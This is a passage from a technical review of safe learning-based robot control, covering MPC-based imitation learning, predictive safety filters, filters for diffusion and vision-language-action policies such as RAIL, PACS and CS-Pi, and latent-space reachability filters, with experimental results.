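The first task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. In one version, the network received the full state and the cart's mass suddenly fell from 1.0 to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. In another, the network received images in which an unfamiliar object appeared, and larger objects raised the uncertainty more. The experimenters converted these images to greyscale because the uncertainty was very sensitive to the object's colour. The second task was to steer a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car at 5 m/s from 80 × 160 pixel camera images. When an obstacle absent from the training data came into view, the uncertainty rose and the expert took over in time to avoid it.

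The runs used to learn the threshold contained the disturbance, so this success does not show that the same threshold would work for a different obstacle. Lee and colleagues also report that in the driving simulator the uncertainty rose far later than they wanted. The method does not bound the network's error while its uncertainty is low. If the network outputs a wrong steering angle with low uncertainty, the expert never takes over.

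### The optimiser as the last layer of the policy

In the second arrangement, the optimiser always computes the action, and learning determines what it optimises. *MPC-based Imitation Learning for Safe and Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Acerbo, Swevers and colleagues, 2022) aims for a lane-keeping system that drives like a particular person without leaving the lane. The lane boundaries are constraints in the MPC problem, and the cost contains parameters θ learned from human demonstrations. These can be fixed numbers or the output of a network that responds to the road ahead.

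To train θ, the learning algorithm needs to compute how a small change in it alters the optimal action. At an optimum, the planned states and actions and the multipliers of the constraints, stacked in a vector $z^*$, satisfy a system of equations $F(z^*,\theta)=0$. If the optimum is locally unique and the set of active constraints does not change, the implicit function theorem gives

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}.$$

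Gradients can therefore pass through the optimiser as through any other network layer. Each training step simulates ten seconds of driving, compares the car's lateral position with the human's and adjusts θ to reduce the difference. Because the simulation is closed-loop, the adjustment accounts for how the optimiser will respond to the new cost.

The human driver completed ten laps of a 1,200-metre simulated track with seven curves at a constant 50 km/h. In the first experiment, the system learned only three cost weights and a preferred distance from the lane centre. Acerbo and colleagues compared it with an ordinary neural network trained on the same demonstrations. They counted 90 lane-boundary crossings by the network and none by the MPC policy. The MPC policy also imitated the driver more accurately, with an error of 0.58 compared with 3.06 for the network, and drove almost as smoothly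 as the human. However, the test segments came from all the laps, so they may overlap with the training data.

In the second experiment, the human driver kept to the inside of the curves, and a network learned to use the road's curvature to choose the car's target position two seconds ahead. Training in closed loop halved the imitation error compared with fitting the target positions directly. The best targets sometimes lay outside the lane. The optimiser's constraints kept the car inside by preventing it from fully following these targets, but aiming for them brought it closer to the driver's path. Requiring the network's own output to be safe would have prevented this improvement.

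The setting was easy for a safeguard because there was no other traffic and the optimiser received the car's exact state and the road's curvature. The formulation has no terminal set, so it does not guarantee that the zero in the results would hold beyond these segments.

### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced the predictive safety filter for policies that learn by trial and error, though the method works with any source of actions. The filter keeps all the constraints of the MPC problem and replaces the cost with

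$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{nom}} - u_0 \rVert .$$

Only the first action appears in the objective, so the remaining actions, which form a backup plan leading into the terminal set, can be as harsh as necessary. If a backup plan exists after the proposed action, then $u_0 = u_{\text{nom}}$ and the filter changes nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) notes that the filter is a special case of MPC.

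Suppose the braking car's filter plans over five steps of 0.5 seconds, with the states at rest as its terminal set. The car is 15 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s when the nominal policy proposes to coast. After one step of coasting, it would be 10 metres away and still moving at 10 m/s. Four steps of full braking would then reduce its speed to 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0 m/s over exactly 10 metres. Because this backup plan exists, the filter accepts coasting.

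If the policy instead proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car reaches 11 m/s with 9.75 metres left. It needs 12.1 metres to stop from that speed, so the filter rejects the proposal. Any acceleration above zero also fails, so the closest permitted action is to coast.

A shorter horizon makes this filter more conservative. With four steps, the car cannot coast for one step and still come to rest by the end of the plan, so the filter would apply full braking at 15 metres and the car would stop 5 metres short of the obstacle. Because the filter has a terminal set, shortening the horizon only restricts the nominal policy, rather than making a crash more likely as it would without one.

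After the car has coasted, the filter has to find another plan, and it always can. It takes the previous plan, removes the coasting step that the car has just executed and adds a final step in which the car stays at rest. The result is four steps of braking followed by one of standing still, which satisfies every constraint. The general argument is the same:

1. At time $k$, the plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ satisfies the constraints and ends at a state $x_N$ in $X_f$.
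2. The system executes $u_0$ and, if the model is exact, arrives at the predicted state $x_1$.
3. Because $X_f$ is control invariant, some action $u_f$ keeps the system in $X_f$ from $x_N$.
4. The plan $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1},u_f$ is therefore feasible at time $k+1$.

By induction, a system that starts with a feasible plan always has one. This property is usually called *recursive feasibility* (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026). As with the earlier filters, it holds regardless of what the nominal policy proposes.

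The terminal set need not be invariant if the filter stores its last plan. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) requires only that a known controller can keep the system within the constraints from every state in the set. The system may briefly leave the set under this controller, so the optimisation can become infeasible even though the system is safe. The filter then follows the rest of the last valid plan into the terminal set and switches to the known controller there. It resumes normal operation as soon as the optimiser finds a new plan.

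Step 2 of the argument is the one that can easily fail if the model is wrong. Suppose the car brakes at only 4 m/s² when the model assumes 5 m/s². After the first braking step, the car is travelling at 8 m/s and is 5.5 metres from the obstacle, but it would need 6.4 metres to stop even at the assumed 5 m/s². The optimisation therefore has no solution, and the stored plan no longer works either.

The standard protection is to plan with tighter constraints. In the linear method, a feedback controller keeps the real state within a known distance of the planned one. This distance defines a *tube* around the plan, and the filter requires the entire tube to satisfy the constraints. In the nonlinear method, the tube widens along the horizon and contains the true trajectory with a chosen probability. The filter also limits how far a plan can enter regions where the learned model is inaccurate.

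If the real error exceeds these margins, engineers often let the optimiser violate the terminal constraint with a large penalty, so that it still returns an action. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* notes that this does not guarantee safety. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) take a more careful approach. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, with slightly tightened constraints and a control barrier function at the end of the plan. They prove that it brings the system back towards the states from which the original filter works. The system may violate constraints on the way, and no recovery method can help a car that already needs more braking than it can produce.

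A predictive filter doesn't need a large precomputed safe set, but it requires a harder calculation at every step. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* explains that this calculation is a quadratic program if the dynamics and constraints are linear. For nonlinear dynamics the problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver can fail to find a safe plan even when one exists. *Model predictive shielding* is a variant that needs less computation because it simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan.

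### Policies that propose several manoeuvres

The distance $\lVert u_{\text{nom}}-u_0\rVert$ is defined for a single proposal, but a generative policy may propose several routes. If the filter receives only the most likely route and that route is blocked, the nearest safe trajectory may be one that stops in front of the blockage.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all the candidates at once. They describe the policy's output as a mixture of $M$ normal distributions over trajectories, each with a mean $\mu_m$, a covariance $\Sigma_m$ and a weight $\alpha_m$. The filter looks for the permitted trajectory that is most probable under the mixture:

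$$\min_{x_{0:N},\,u_{0:N-1}}\ -\log \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathcal N(x_{0:N};\,\mu_m,\Sigma_m).$$

Each normal density is the exponential of a negative squared distance, so this is a *log-sum-exp* objective. If an obstacle rules out every trajectory near the most likely candidate, that candidate contributes little to the sum and another can dominate. The filter can therefore switch manoeuvres without a separate switching rule, and it solves one optimisation problem per step however many candidates there are.

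The experiment used a simulated car park with four spaces. Four policies, each trained by reinforcement learning to reach one space, supplied the candidates. One competing filter tracked only the candidate with the highest weight. The other, called parallel, filtered all four separately and executed the result with the best predicted return over the horizon. The experiment tested each filter from 50 starting positions in two layouts, one of which had a wall blocking the side favoured at the start. Success meant reaching any space within 50 seconds without a collision.

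| Layout | Horizon | Single candidate | Parallel | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured side blocked | 1 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 48/50 |
| Favoured side blocked | 2 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Open | 1 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Open | 2 s | 50/50 | 17/50 | 49/50 |

No filter allowed a collision. In the failed runs, the car typically stopped and never reached a space. With the two-second horizon and four candidates, the log-sum-exp filter took about 80 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, which is within the 100-millisecond control step. The parallel filter exceeded the control step, taking 237 milliseconds in the blocked layout and 351 in the open one.

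The advantage is clear when the route is blocked. In the open layout, the comparison depends heavily on the horizon, since doubling it took the single-candidate filter from no successes to 50. The absence of collisions is also less impressive than it looks, because the simulated car reaches any commanded speed, including zero, within a single step and can therefore stop almost at once. Jun and Joa acknowledge that their filter has no guarantee of recursive feasibility, and a car that needs time to brake would test that weakness much more severely.

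*Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Holzmann, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses MPC as the main controller. A flow-matching model, trained on about 1,800 demonstrations in which a person steered a simulated robot between obstacles, generates candidate paths. The system picks one that avoids the known obstacles. MPC then follows that path, setting the speed and avoiding any new obstacles that the robot's simulated lidar detects.

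Adding a correction to each generation step could also push the generated path itself away from new obstacles. Holzmann and colleagues found this unreliable with the few steps that real-time operation allows. A weak correction had almost no effect, and a strong one risked producing paths unlike any in the demonstrations.

The MPC's terminal constraint requires the robot to be back on the path by the end of the horizon. A large obstacle can make that impossible, so up to 15 optimisers with different horizons run in parallel, and the robot executes the plan with the shortest feasible horizon. Once the robot has passed the obstacle, the flow-matching model generates new paths. It starts from a noisy copy of the MPC's current plan instead of pure noise, so the new paths stay close to a route that is already clear and take only two steps to generate.

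The tests covered four arrangements of unfamiliar obstacles, with ten runs for each combination of settings. When the longest available horizon was 1.8 seconds, the controller sometimes found no feasible plan. At 3.8 seconds, all but one combination succeeded in all ten runs, and the other succeeded in nine. Generating new paths only after passing an obstacle worked every time at 2.2 and 3.8 seconds, and needed fewer calls to the flow-matching model than the alternatives.

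These are good results for static obstacles in simulation, but the terminal constraint only requires the robot to end on the path, which serves the task but does not guarantee that the robot can remain safe afterwards. This problem does not show in the simulation because, as in the car park, the robot sets its speed directly and can stop within one step.

### Constraints during training only

The fourth approach removes the optimiser from the robot altogether. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) use a safety filter to train a network that then drives without one. Each round of training begins with an ordinary imitation step, which moves the network's actions towards the expert's. Several safety steps follow. For each training state $x_i$, the filter computes the safe action $\Pi(\pi_\theta(x_i))$ closest to the network's current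 action $\pi_\theta(x_i)$, and the network takes a step that reduces

$$\Phi(\theta) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - \Pi(\pi_\theta(x_i)) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is now the number of training states. The number of safety steps per round grows slowly, from one to eight in the racing experiment.

Separate safety steps avoid a trade-off that arises when Φ is added to the imitation loss with a weight λ. The slope of Φ is zero at the edge of the safe actions, so if the expert's action lies outside, the imitation loss still pulls the network's action over the edge. The network's action then settles outside by a distance proportional to 1/λ. Raising λ reduces this violation but forces smaller training steps.

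The racing experiment used DAgger to train networks to imitate an MPC expert driving a simulated car on an L-shaped track. The expert was fast but left the permitted region in 31 of 120 episodes. The filter allowed an action only if the car could then brake and steer to the centre line without leaving a slightly narrowed track. Every network in the following table drove without a filter.

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
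|---|---|---|
| Imitate the expert | 55/360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitate the filtered expert | 24/360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Weighted penalty, λ = 0.1 (best) | 21/360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved safety steps, λ = 10 | 7/720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

The interleaved network was thus the safest and lost no speed. A penalty version with the same number of safety updates, also at λ = 10, still had violations in 41 of 720 episodes, so extra computation does not explain the difference between the two methods. The expert with a filter at run time had no violations and lapped in 5.219 seconds.

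Cao and Borrelli also prove that, under certain conditions, the network's actions on the training states converge to safe actions close to the best safe imitation. The main condition is that each safety step moves the actions mostly towards the safe set. A constant $\kappa_S$ measures how far the steps deviate from that direction, with 0 for a perfect step, and a similar constant $\kappa$ does the same for the imitation steps. The bound on the distance from the best safe imitation requires $\kappa+\kappa_S<1$.

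This condition fails in racing. The filter would have changed the action in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states used for the safety steps. The policy uses the same network weights for all states, so correcting those few also changed the actions in the others. Between 88 and 95 per cent of the total squared change fell on states that needed no correction, which puts $\kappa_S$ at roughly 0.94 or more. In a simpler control problem with similarly rare corrections, additional safety steps stopped helping. The theory did match a version of that problem in which about 70 per cent of the training states needed correction.

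The improvement in racing came from the data that DAgger collected, because a network with safety steps visits different states during training. To test this explanation, Cao and Borrelli trained a new network by plain imitation on the final data set from an interleaved run. It had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, almost as few as networks trained with safety steps. A network trained in the same way on data from a plain imitation run had them in 110. They did not repeat the test for the penalty method, so it is unclear whether data also explain why that method did worse. The finding suggests that the benefit depends on an expert that can label new states throughout training, and that a fixed set of demonstrations might yield much less.

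### Guarantee, computing time and state estimate

| Role of MPC | Guarantee at run time | Computation per step | State estimate at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | None for the network | Network only, repeated if it estimates uncertainty | Only for a fallback or tracking controller |
| Final layer | Constraints hold in each plan, as long as one exists | One optimisation | Required |
| Predictive filter | Constraints hold at all times if the model and terminal set are valid | Network and one optimisation | Required |
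| Corrections in training | None | Network only | Not required for safety |

A final layer can have the same guarantee as a filter if engineers give it an invariant terminal set, which the lane-keeping and flow-matching systems lacked. The choice between a final layer and a filter then depends on what the learned component produces. A filter accepts actions from any existing policy, while a final layer needs a policy that outputs a path or cost parameters. However, the final layer's optimiser can improve the whole manoeuvre instead of correcting one action at a time.

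The measured times come from different computers and problems, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable. Sun and colleagues' network took microseconds, while their five-step optimiser and Jun and Joa's filter each took around 80 milliseconds. That is fast enough for ten decisions a second, but a hundred would require a linear problem or a much faster solver.

The need for a state estimate is the harder restriction for end-to-end policies. All the final layers and filters described here received positions and speeds from a simulator, and obstacle data from the simulator or a simulated lidar. Only Lee and colleagues' network worked from camera images, and its fallback still needed the state. Training-time correction could in principle avoid the problem, because a simulator can supply the exact state while the network learns from images. Cao and Borrelli did not test this, because their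 racing network also received the full state. They still consider a run-time filter a sensible fallback.

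## How a filter can make an imitation-learned policy fail

A safety filter guarantees only that the robot avoids the forbidden states, whatever the nominal policy proposes. The policy still has to finish the task from wherever the filter leaves the robot, and an imitation-learned policy is reliable only near the states in its demonstrations.

Suppose an arm has learned to carry a cup low across a table, and a wine glass now stands in the way. A barrier filter lifts the gripper over the glass. No demonstration reached that height, so the policy's next actions are less accurate, and the arm may drift or hover without setting the cup down. This is compounding error in which the filter causes the first deviation. The filter can also cause many more, because the policy may keep steering the arm toward the blocked route while the filter keeps pushing it away. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025)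 saw an arm avoid an obstacle, end up higher than in most of the training data, and then behave erratically. They call this *safety-induced distribution shift*.

When a policy predicts actions in chunks, it receives no information about a filter's correction until it predicts the next chunk, as Agarwal (2026) points out in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. Many policies output displacements, such as two centimetres forward. If the filter raises the gripper by five centimetres during the third action, the remaining displacements were predicted for the original path, so the chunk ends five centimetres too high.

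### RAIL: fewer collisions and longer runs

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) measured how much performance an imitation-learned policy loses under a hard constraint. Its filter, reachability-aided imitation learning, examines the part of an action chunk that the robot is about to execute. The filter computes a volume containing every point the arm could pass through, including between time steps, and checks whether it overlaps any obstacles. It then looks for a stopping manoeuvre that the robot could perform afterwards. If either check fails, the robot follows the last stopping manoeuvre that passed, much as a predictive safety filter falls back on its stored plan.

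In simulation, a robot arm had to pick a can out of clutter and place it in a bin. The two policies were a diffusion policy and ACT, a transformer that predicts chunks of actions. The results are averages over five training runs of each policy, with 50 episodes per run.

| Controller | Task success | Success without a violation | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
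| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

RAIL eliminated collisions, but task success fell by 10 points for the diffusion policy and 16 for ACT. Some of the lost successes had depended on pushing the clutter aside, which the filter is meant to prevent. But ACT's rate of safe success also fell, from 62 to 58 per cent, so the filter must also have made some runs fail that would have been both safe and successful. One likely reason is that it overestimates the arm's volume and so rejects some harmless plans.

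The diffusion policy's runs became almost twice as long, which Jung and colleagues attribute to the policy and the filter often opposing each other. They also tested eight variants of each policy. When the robot executed eight actions per chunk, RAIL raised safe success by an average of 9.25 points for diffusion and 2 for ACT. With 16 actions, safe success rose by 2.25 points for diffusion and fell by 7.2 for ACT. Longer sequences of actions may be harder to approve as a whole, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

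The filter reduced task success much less in two simulated mazes. Task success fell from 100 per cent to 97 and 95 per cent, while safe success rose from 15 per cent to the same figures. The robot was a point with a four-number state, so the training data probably covered most of the states in which the filter could leave it.

RAIL assumes stationary obstacles and took 0.42 seconds per plan on a real arm. It also has to predict what the policy will observe after the current actions, which is feasible for joint angles and object positions but hard for camera images.

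### PACS: braking without leaving the path

If leaving the demonstrated path causes the trouble, a filter can slow the robot down on that path instead. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built such a path-consistent safety filter, PACS, for diffusion and flow-matching policies. It works in four steps:

1. The policy outputs a chunk of changes in joint angle. PACS adds them up from the current position to get a series of waypoints.
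2. A planner computes the fastest motion through all the waypoints that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
3. Up to 1,000 times a second, PACS considers a short stretch of this motion followed by a stop along the same path. It computes the space that the arm could occupy during that time and the space that nearby people or objects could reach.
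4. If the safety constraint holds throughout, the arm executes the stretch. If not, it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check, and it can continue along the path once the way is clear.

The constraint has two versions, both based on an industrial standard for robots that work beside people. *Speed and separation monitoring* requires the arm to be at rest whenever contact is possible. *Power and force limiting* allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold. Römer and colleagues set this threshold at 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand the arm could clamp, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face.

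Slowing down could itself put the policy's inputs out of distribution if they include speed, so on the real robot the policy receives only images and joint angles.

The simulated tests used three tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, with a ball moving over the tabletop as an added hazard. The policy received object poses instead of images. The table gives task success over 100 rollouts per task.

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
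|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS trajectory, braking off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, at rest if contact is possible | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, contact energy limited | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The second row, which Römer and colleagues label OFF, uses the same joint trajectory as PACS but never executes a stop, so it separates the effect of the trajectory from the effect of braking. Average success fell from 0.91 to 0.70 without any safety intervention, and braking changed it by at most two more points. Römer and colleagues attribute the first drop mainly to small errors in converting gripper poses to joint angles. They aimed to keep PACS within five points of the unsafe policy, but it met that target only relative to OFF. Its success was about 20 points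 lower than the original controller's.

A test on the real robot, where the policy already outputs joint angles and no conversion is needed, supports the explanation. In a sorting task without a person present, the success rate was 0.93 both with and without the trajectory planner, and the planner shortened the average run from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds.

The barrier filter also used the conversion, so 0.70 is a fairer baseline for it than 0.91. The drop to 0.04 is still very large. However, the result comes from one barrier design, tested with a ball that moves over the surface where the arm has to work. The success rates alone don't show whether the policy failed because it reached states unlike its training data or because the arm never got past the ball.

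Planning one trajectory through the whole chunk also mattered. A version of PACS that planned a separate motion for each action averaged only 0.41 and 0.44 under the two constraints.

On the real robot, each condition had 30 rollouts. The arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face.

| Task and policy | Success, braking off | Success with PACS |
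|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Handover, diffusion | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Handover, SmolVLA (a small VLA) | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Feeding, diffusion | 0.63 | 0.63 |

No run with PACS violated its constraint, while every run without braking did, for 56 per cent of the time on average. A violation means that a person or object could have reached the arm while it was moving too fast, so it does not imply a collision.

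In the sorting task, a barrier filter succeeded in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for PACS. Plots of the gripper's path show that the barrier filter pushed the gripper outside the region covered by the demonstrations, from which it often did not recover. This is better evidence for distribution shift than the simulated success rates, although it comes from a single task.

PACS can prove safety only if it has object positions with a known maximum error and accounts for sensor delay. People must also stay within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration, and the arm must follow its trajectory within a known tolerance. The filter needs object positions even if the policy works from images.

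### Filters on vision-language-action models

Barrier filters have done much better on VLAs than the 0.04 suggests. Hu and colleagues added one called AEGIS to π0.5, the successor to the VLA π0. Before each run, a vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, and AEGIS fits an ellipsoid around it using points from depth cameras. A barrier function then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, away from the first. On SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 1,600 cluttered episodes, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent.

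A filter can raise the success rate because collisions also cause task failures. If the arm knocks over a milk carton, the carton may land in front of the object the arm has to pick up. The filter prevents such accidents but also pushes the arm into unfamiliar states, so whether success rises or falls depends on which happens more often.

On the benchmark's longest tasks, however, AEGIS lowered success from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop with a different filter for π0.5. This filter uses one of the VLA's attention heads, which weight different regions of the image, to determine which object the arm is approaching. It treats everything else as an obstacle and tracks it throughout the run. On the long tasks, success fell from 58.5 to 49 per cent and from 47 to 35 per cent with stationary obstacles, and from 63.5 to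 45.5 per cent with moving ones. Longer runs give an unfamiliar state more time to cause a failure, though neither experiment isolates length as the cause. When AEGIS could correct the gripper's position but not its orientation, success on the long tasks rose from 35.8 to 43.8 per cent.

Both filters protect only the gripper, whereas Agarwal's shield also covers the wrist and forearm and tracks a moving hazard in the camera image. In tests of the π0.5 policy with six kinds of hazard motion, the shield reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent. Task success fell from 62.93 to 61.38 per cent.

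With stationary hazards, the shield barely changed the total number of failures, but it changed how the runs failed. The share of episodes that avoided the hazard but did not complete the task rose from 1.5 to 21.94 per cent. Most failed runs without the shield had also disturbed the hazard, whereas more than half of those with it had not. This is an improvement if the hazard is dangerous, such as a glass of acid, but it does not make the robot better at completing its task.

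On a physical arm, the shield reduced episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11. The samples are too small to say whether the shield caused the drop in placements.

Some collisions would remain even with better perception. In one of the moving conditions, the shield allowed collisions in 18.43 per cent of episodes when it received the hazard's exact shape and motion, compared with 22.44 per cent when it used cameras. The shield only approximates how the forearm moves in response to a gripper command, and its calculations ignore the hazard's velocity. If it finds no permitted action, it executes the policy's original one, whereas Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop.

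### When stopping is harmful or not enough

PACS treats an arm at rest as safe, and Römer and colleagues did not test a task in which stopping causes harm. If a person coughs while the robot is feeding them, the path-consistent response is to stop with the fork in their mouth, although withdrawing it might be safer. The energy threshold limits how hard the arm can hit a hand against the table, but not how long the stationary arm keeps the hand trapped. Such tasks need another fallback and a safe set that excludes states where stopping is dangerous.

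Braking along the path also works only if timing does not affect the result. An arm that slows down while tossing an object into a box can follow the demonstrated path exactly and still miss.

A blocked route is a more common problem. The arm can wait for a person to move their hand out of its path, but waiting does not help if someone has left a box there. PACS stops the arm, the policy predicts another chunk from almost the same image, and PACS stops the arm again unless the new chunk happens to follow a different route. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving objects and left stationary ones to future work.

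### Building the constraint into action generation

A generative policy may be able to produce another path around the box. The simplest way to find one is *rejection sampling*, which draws new chunks until one is safe. Every executed chunk then comes unchanged from the policy, but sampling takes impractically long when safe chunks are rare. Several methods therefore apply the constraint during denoising, the steps that generate a chunk.

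*Gradient guidance* adds a cost, such as one that grows as the arm approaches an obstacle, and shifts each denoising step towards lower cost. It needs no retraining, but it requires a differentiable cost and doesn't guarantee that the final chunk is safe. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) points out that the cost is meaningful only for a finished motion, while guidance evaluates it on the policy's current estimate, which averages over all the motions still possible. That average can pass straight through an obstacle, where the gradient may not point towards either way around it.

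*Projection* moves the sample to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, either at every denoising step or once at the end. If the projection is exact, the chunk satisfies the constraint. Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, note that projection during denoising is limited to convex constraints and can be very slow. Projection may also produce a motion that the policy would almost never generate, which brings back the distribution shift. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) offers alternatives to projection, including primal-dual methods, which adjust the weight of a penalty according to how far the sample violates the constraint.

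*Barrier conditions* can also steer the sample into the safe set as denoising proceeds. SafeDiffuser, for example, solves a quadratic program at every denoising step. Such methods can certify that the generated motion is safe under their assumptions, which include a differentiable barrier function. But Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that a certified motion may still be implausible, and that a gradual correction may not move the sample from a blocked route to an open one. According to Römer and colleagues, the computation required has limited projection and barrier methods in denoising to systems with few variables or to offline planning.

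CS-Pi combines projection with rejection. It draws a chunk, projects it to the nearest safe chunk $a_c$ and measures the distance $\delta$ between the two. It does not execute $a_c$, but mixes it with fresh noise $\epsilon$,

$$a_n = n\,a_c + (1-n)\,\epsilon, \qquad n = \frac{k}{k+\delta},$$

and lets the unmodified policy denoise the result. With $k = 1$, a chunk that was 0.1 from safety keeps 91 per cent of $a_c$ in the mixture, so the next draw stays close by. A chunk at distance 1 keeps only half, which gives the policy a chance to switch to another route. The loop ends when a draw is safe within a small tolerance. If none is after a fixed number of attempts, CS-Pi projects the last draw and the robot executes that.

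In a simulated shelf task with obstacles absent from the demonstrations, CS-Pi completed 81 per cent of runs without a collision, compared with 55 per cent for projection and 32 per cent for guidance. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, the rates were 55 per cent for CS-Pi and 40 per cent for projection. The constraint applies to one chunk at a time, so ensuring a safe continuation would require a stopping manoeuvre after each chunk, as in RAIL.

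Jung, Mishra and colleagues partly achieve this by generating the plan and its safety correction together. At each denoising step, their method draws many pairs of plans and corrections and gives more weight to compatible pairs. This steers the policy away from plans that the safety module cannot repair. The method does not guarantee a feasible pair, so an ordinary optimisation step still has to correct any infeasible ones.

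No sampling method can find a safe, familiar route if the demonstrations contain none. If every demonstration passes the box on the left and the left is blocked, any safe way to finish the task is out of distribution. Hu and colleagues therefore propose adding training data from the states that filters push the robot into. Running DAgger with the filter on would be one way to collect such data.

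## Safety filters that work from camera images

The filters described so far need a measured state and a written failure set, and an end-to-end policy supplies neither. Engineers can estimate obstacle positions from depth cameras to prevent collisions, as AEGIS does, but positions are not enough to prevent spills. When an arm lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the bag hides the sweets from the camera, and nobody has a usable equation for how the bag folds. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets are lying on the table. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter from such judgements in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*.

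### Reachability in a learned latent space

The *latent safety filter* keeps the structure of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds the states from which failure is unavoidable, but replaces its components with neural networks.

A world model replaces the state and the dynamics. Its encoder turns each observation into a *latent state* $z$, a long list of numbers that summarises the scene. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from $z$ and an action. The world model learns from recorded runs of any quality, including random motion and failures.

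A classifier $\ell(z)$ replaces the failure set. In each recording, a person marks the frame where a failure becomes visible, and the classifier learns to output positive numbers for earlier frames and negative numbers for later ones. Labelling 1,300 recordings took one researcher about two and a half hours.

The value function follows the same recursion as before, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 to make the computation converge:

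$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. In the simulations $z$ had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid. A reinforcement-learning algorithm therefore approximates $V$ by trying out actions inside the world model, while the real robot stays still. The algorithm also learns a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value.

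At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the nominal policy's action. If the value of that state exceeds a threshold ε, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy, which can be learned without demonstrations of recoveries, takes over.

The recursion uses an average where the earlier one used the worst case. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state with value 0.8 or one with value −0.2. The average is 0.3, so a filter that switches at zero permits the action, even though it makes failure unavoidable half the time. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the worst of several sampled predictions could replace the average.

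### A car, two blocks and a bag of Skittles

In the first test, a simulated car drove at 1 m/s and had to steer around a round obstacle. The filter received an image and the car's heading, and the world model learned from 2,000 runs of random steering. The exact safe set is known for this problem, so Nakamura and colleagues compared the result with it and with a second learned filter that received the true state and dynamics.

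The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe, compared with 1.1 per cent for the filter given the true state. It wrongly classified 2.1 per cent as unsafe, compared with 0.8 per cent for the other filter. From 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, its safety policy avoided a crash 240 times, and the other filter's policy did so 246 times. The image-based filter therefore performed nearly as well when the data covered nearly everything the car could do. When the experimenters removed all right turns from the data, the filter treated every state that required a right turn as unsafe.

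In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against all contact would have been too strict. In one run, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier registered a failure at step 28, by which time they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a red block was knocked over from 36 to 20 per cent and raised safe success from 64 to 80 per cent.

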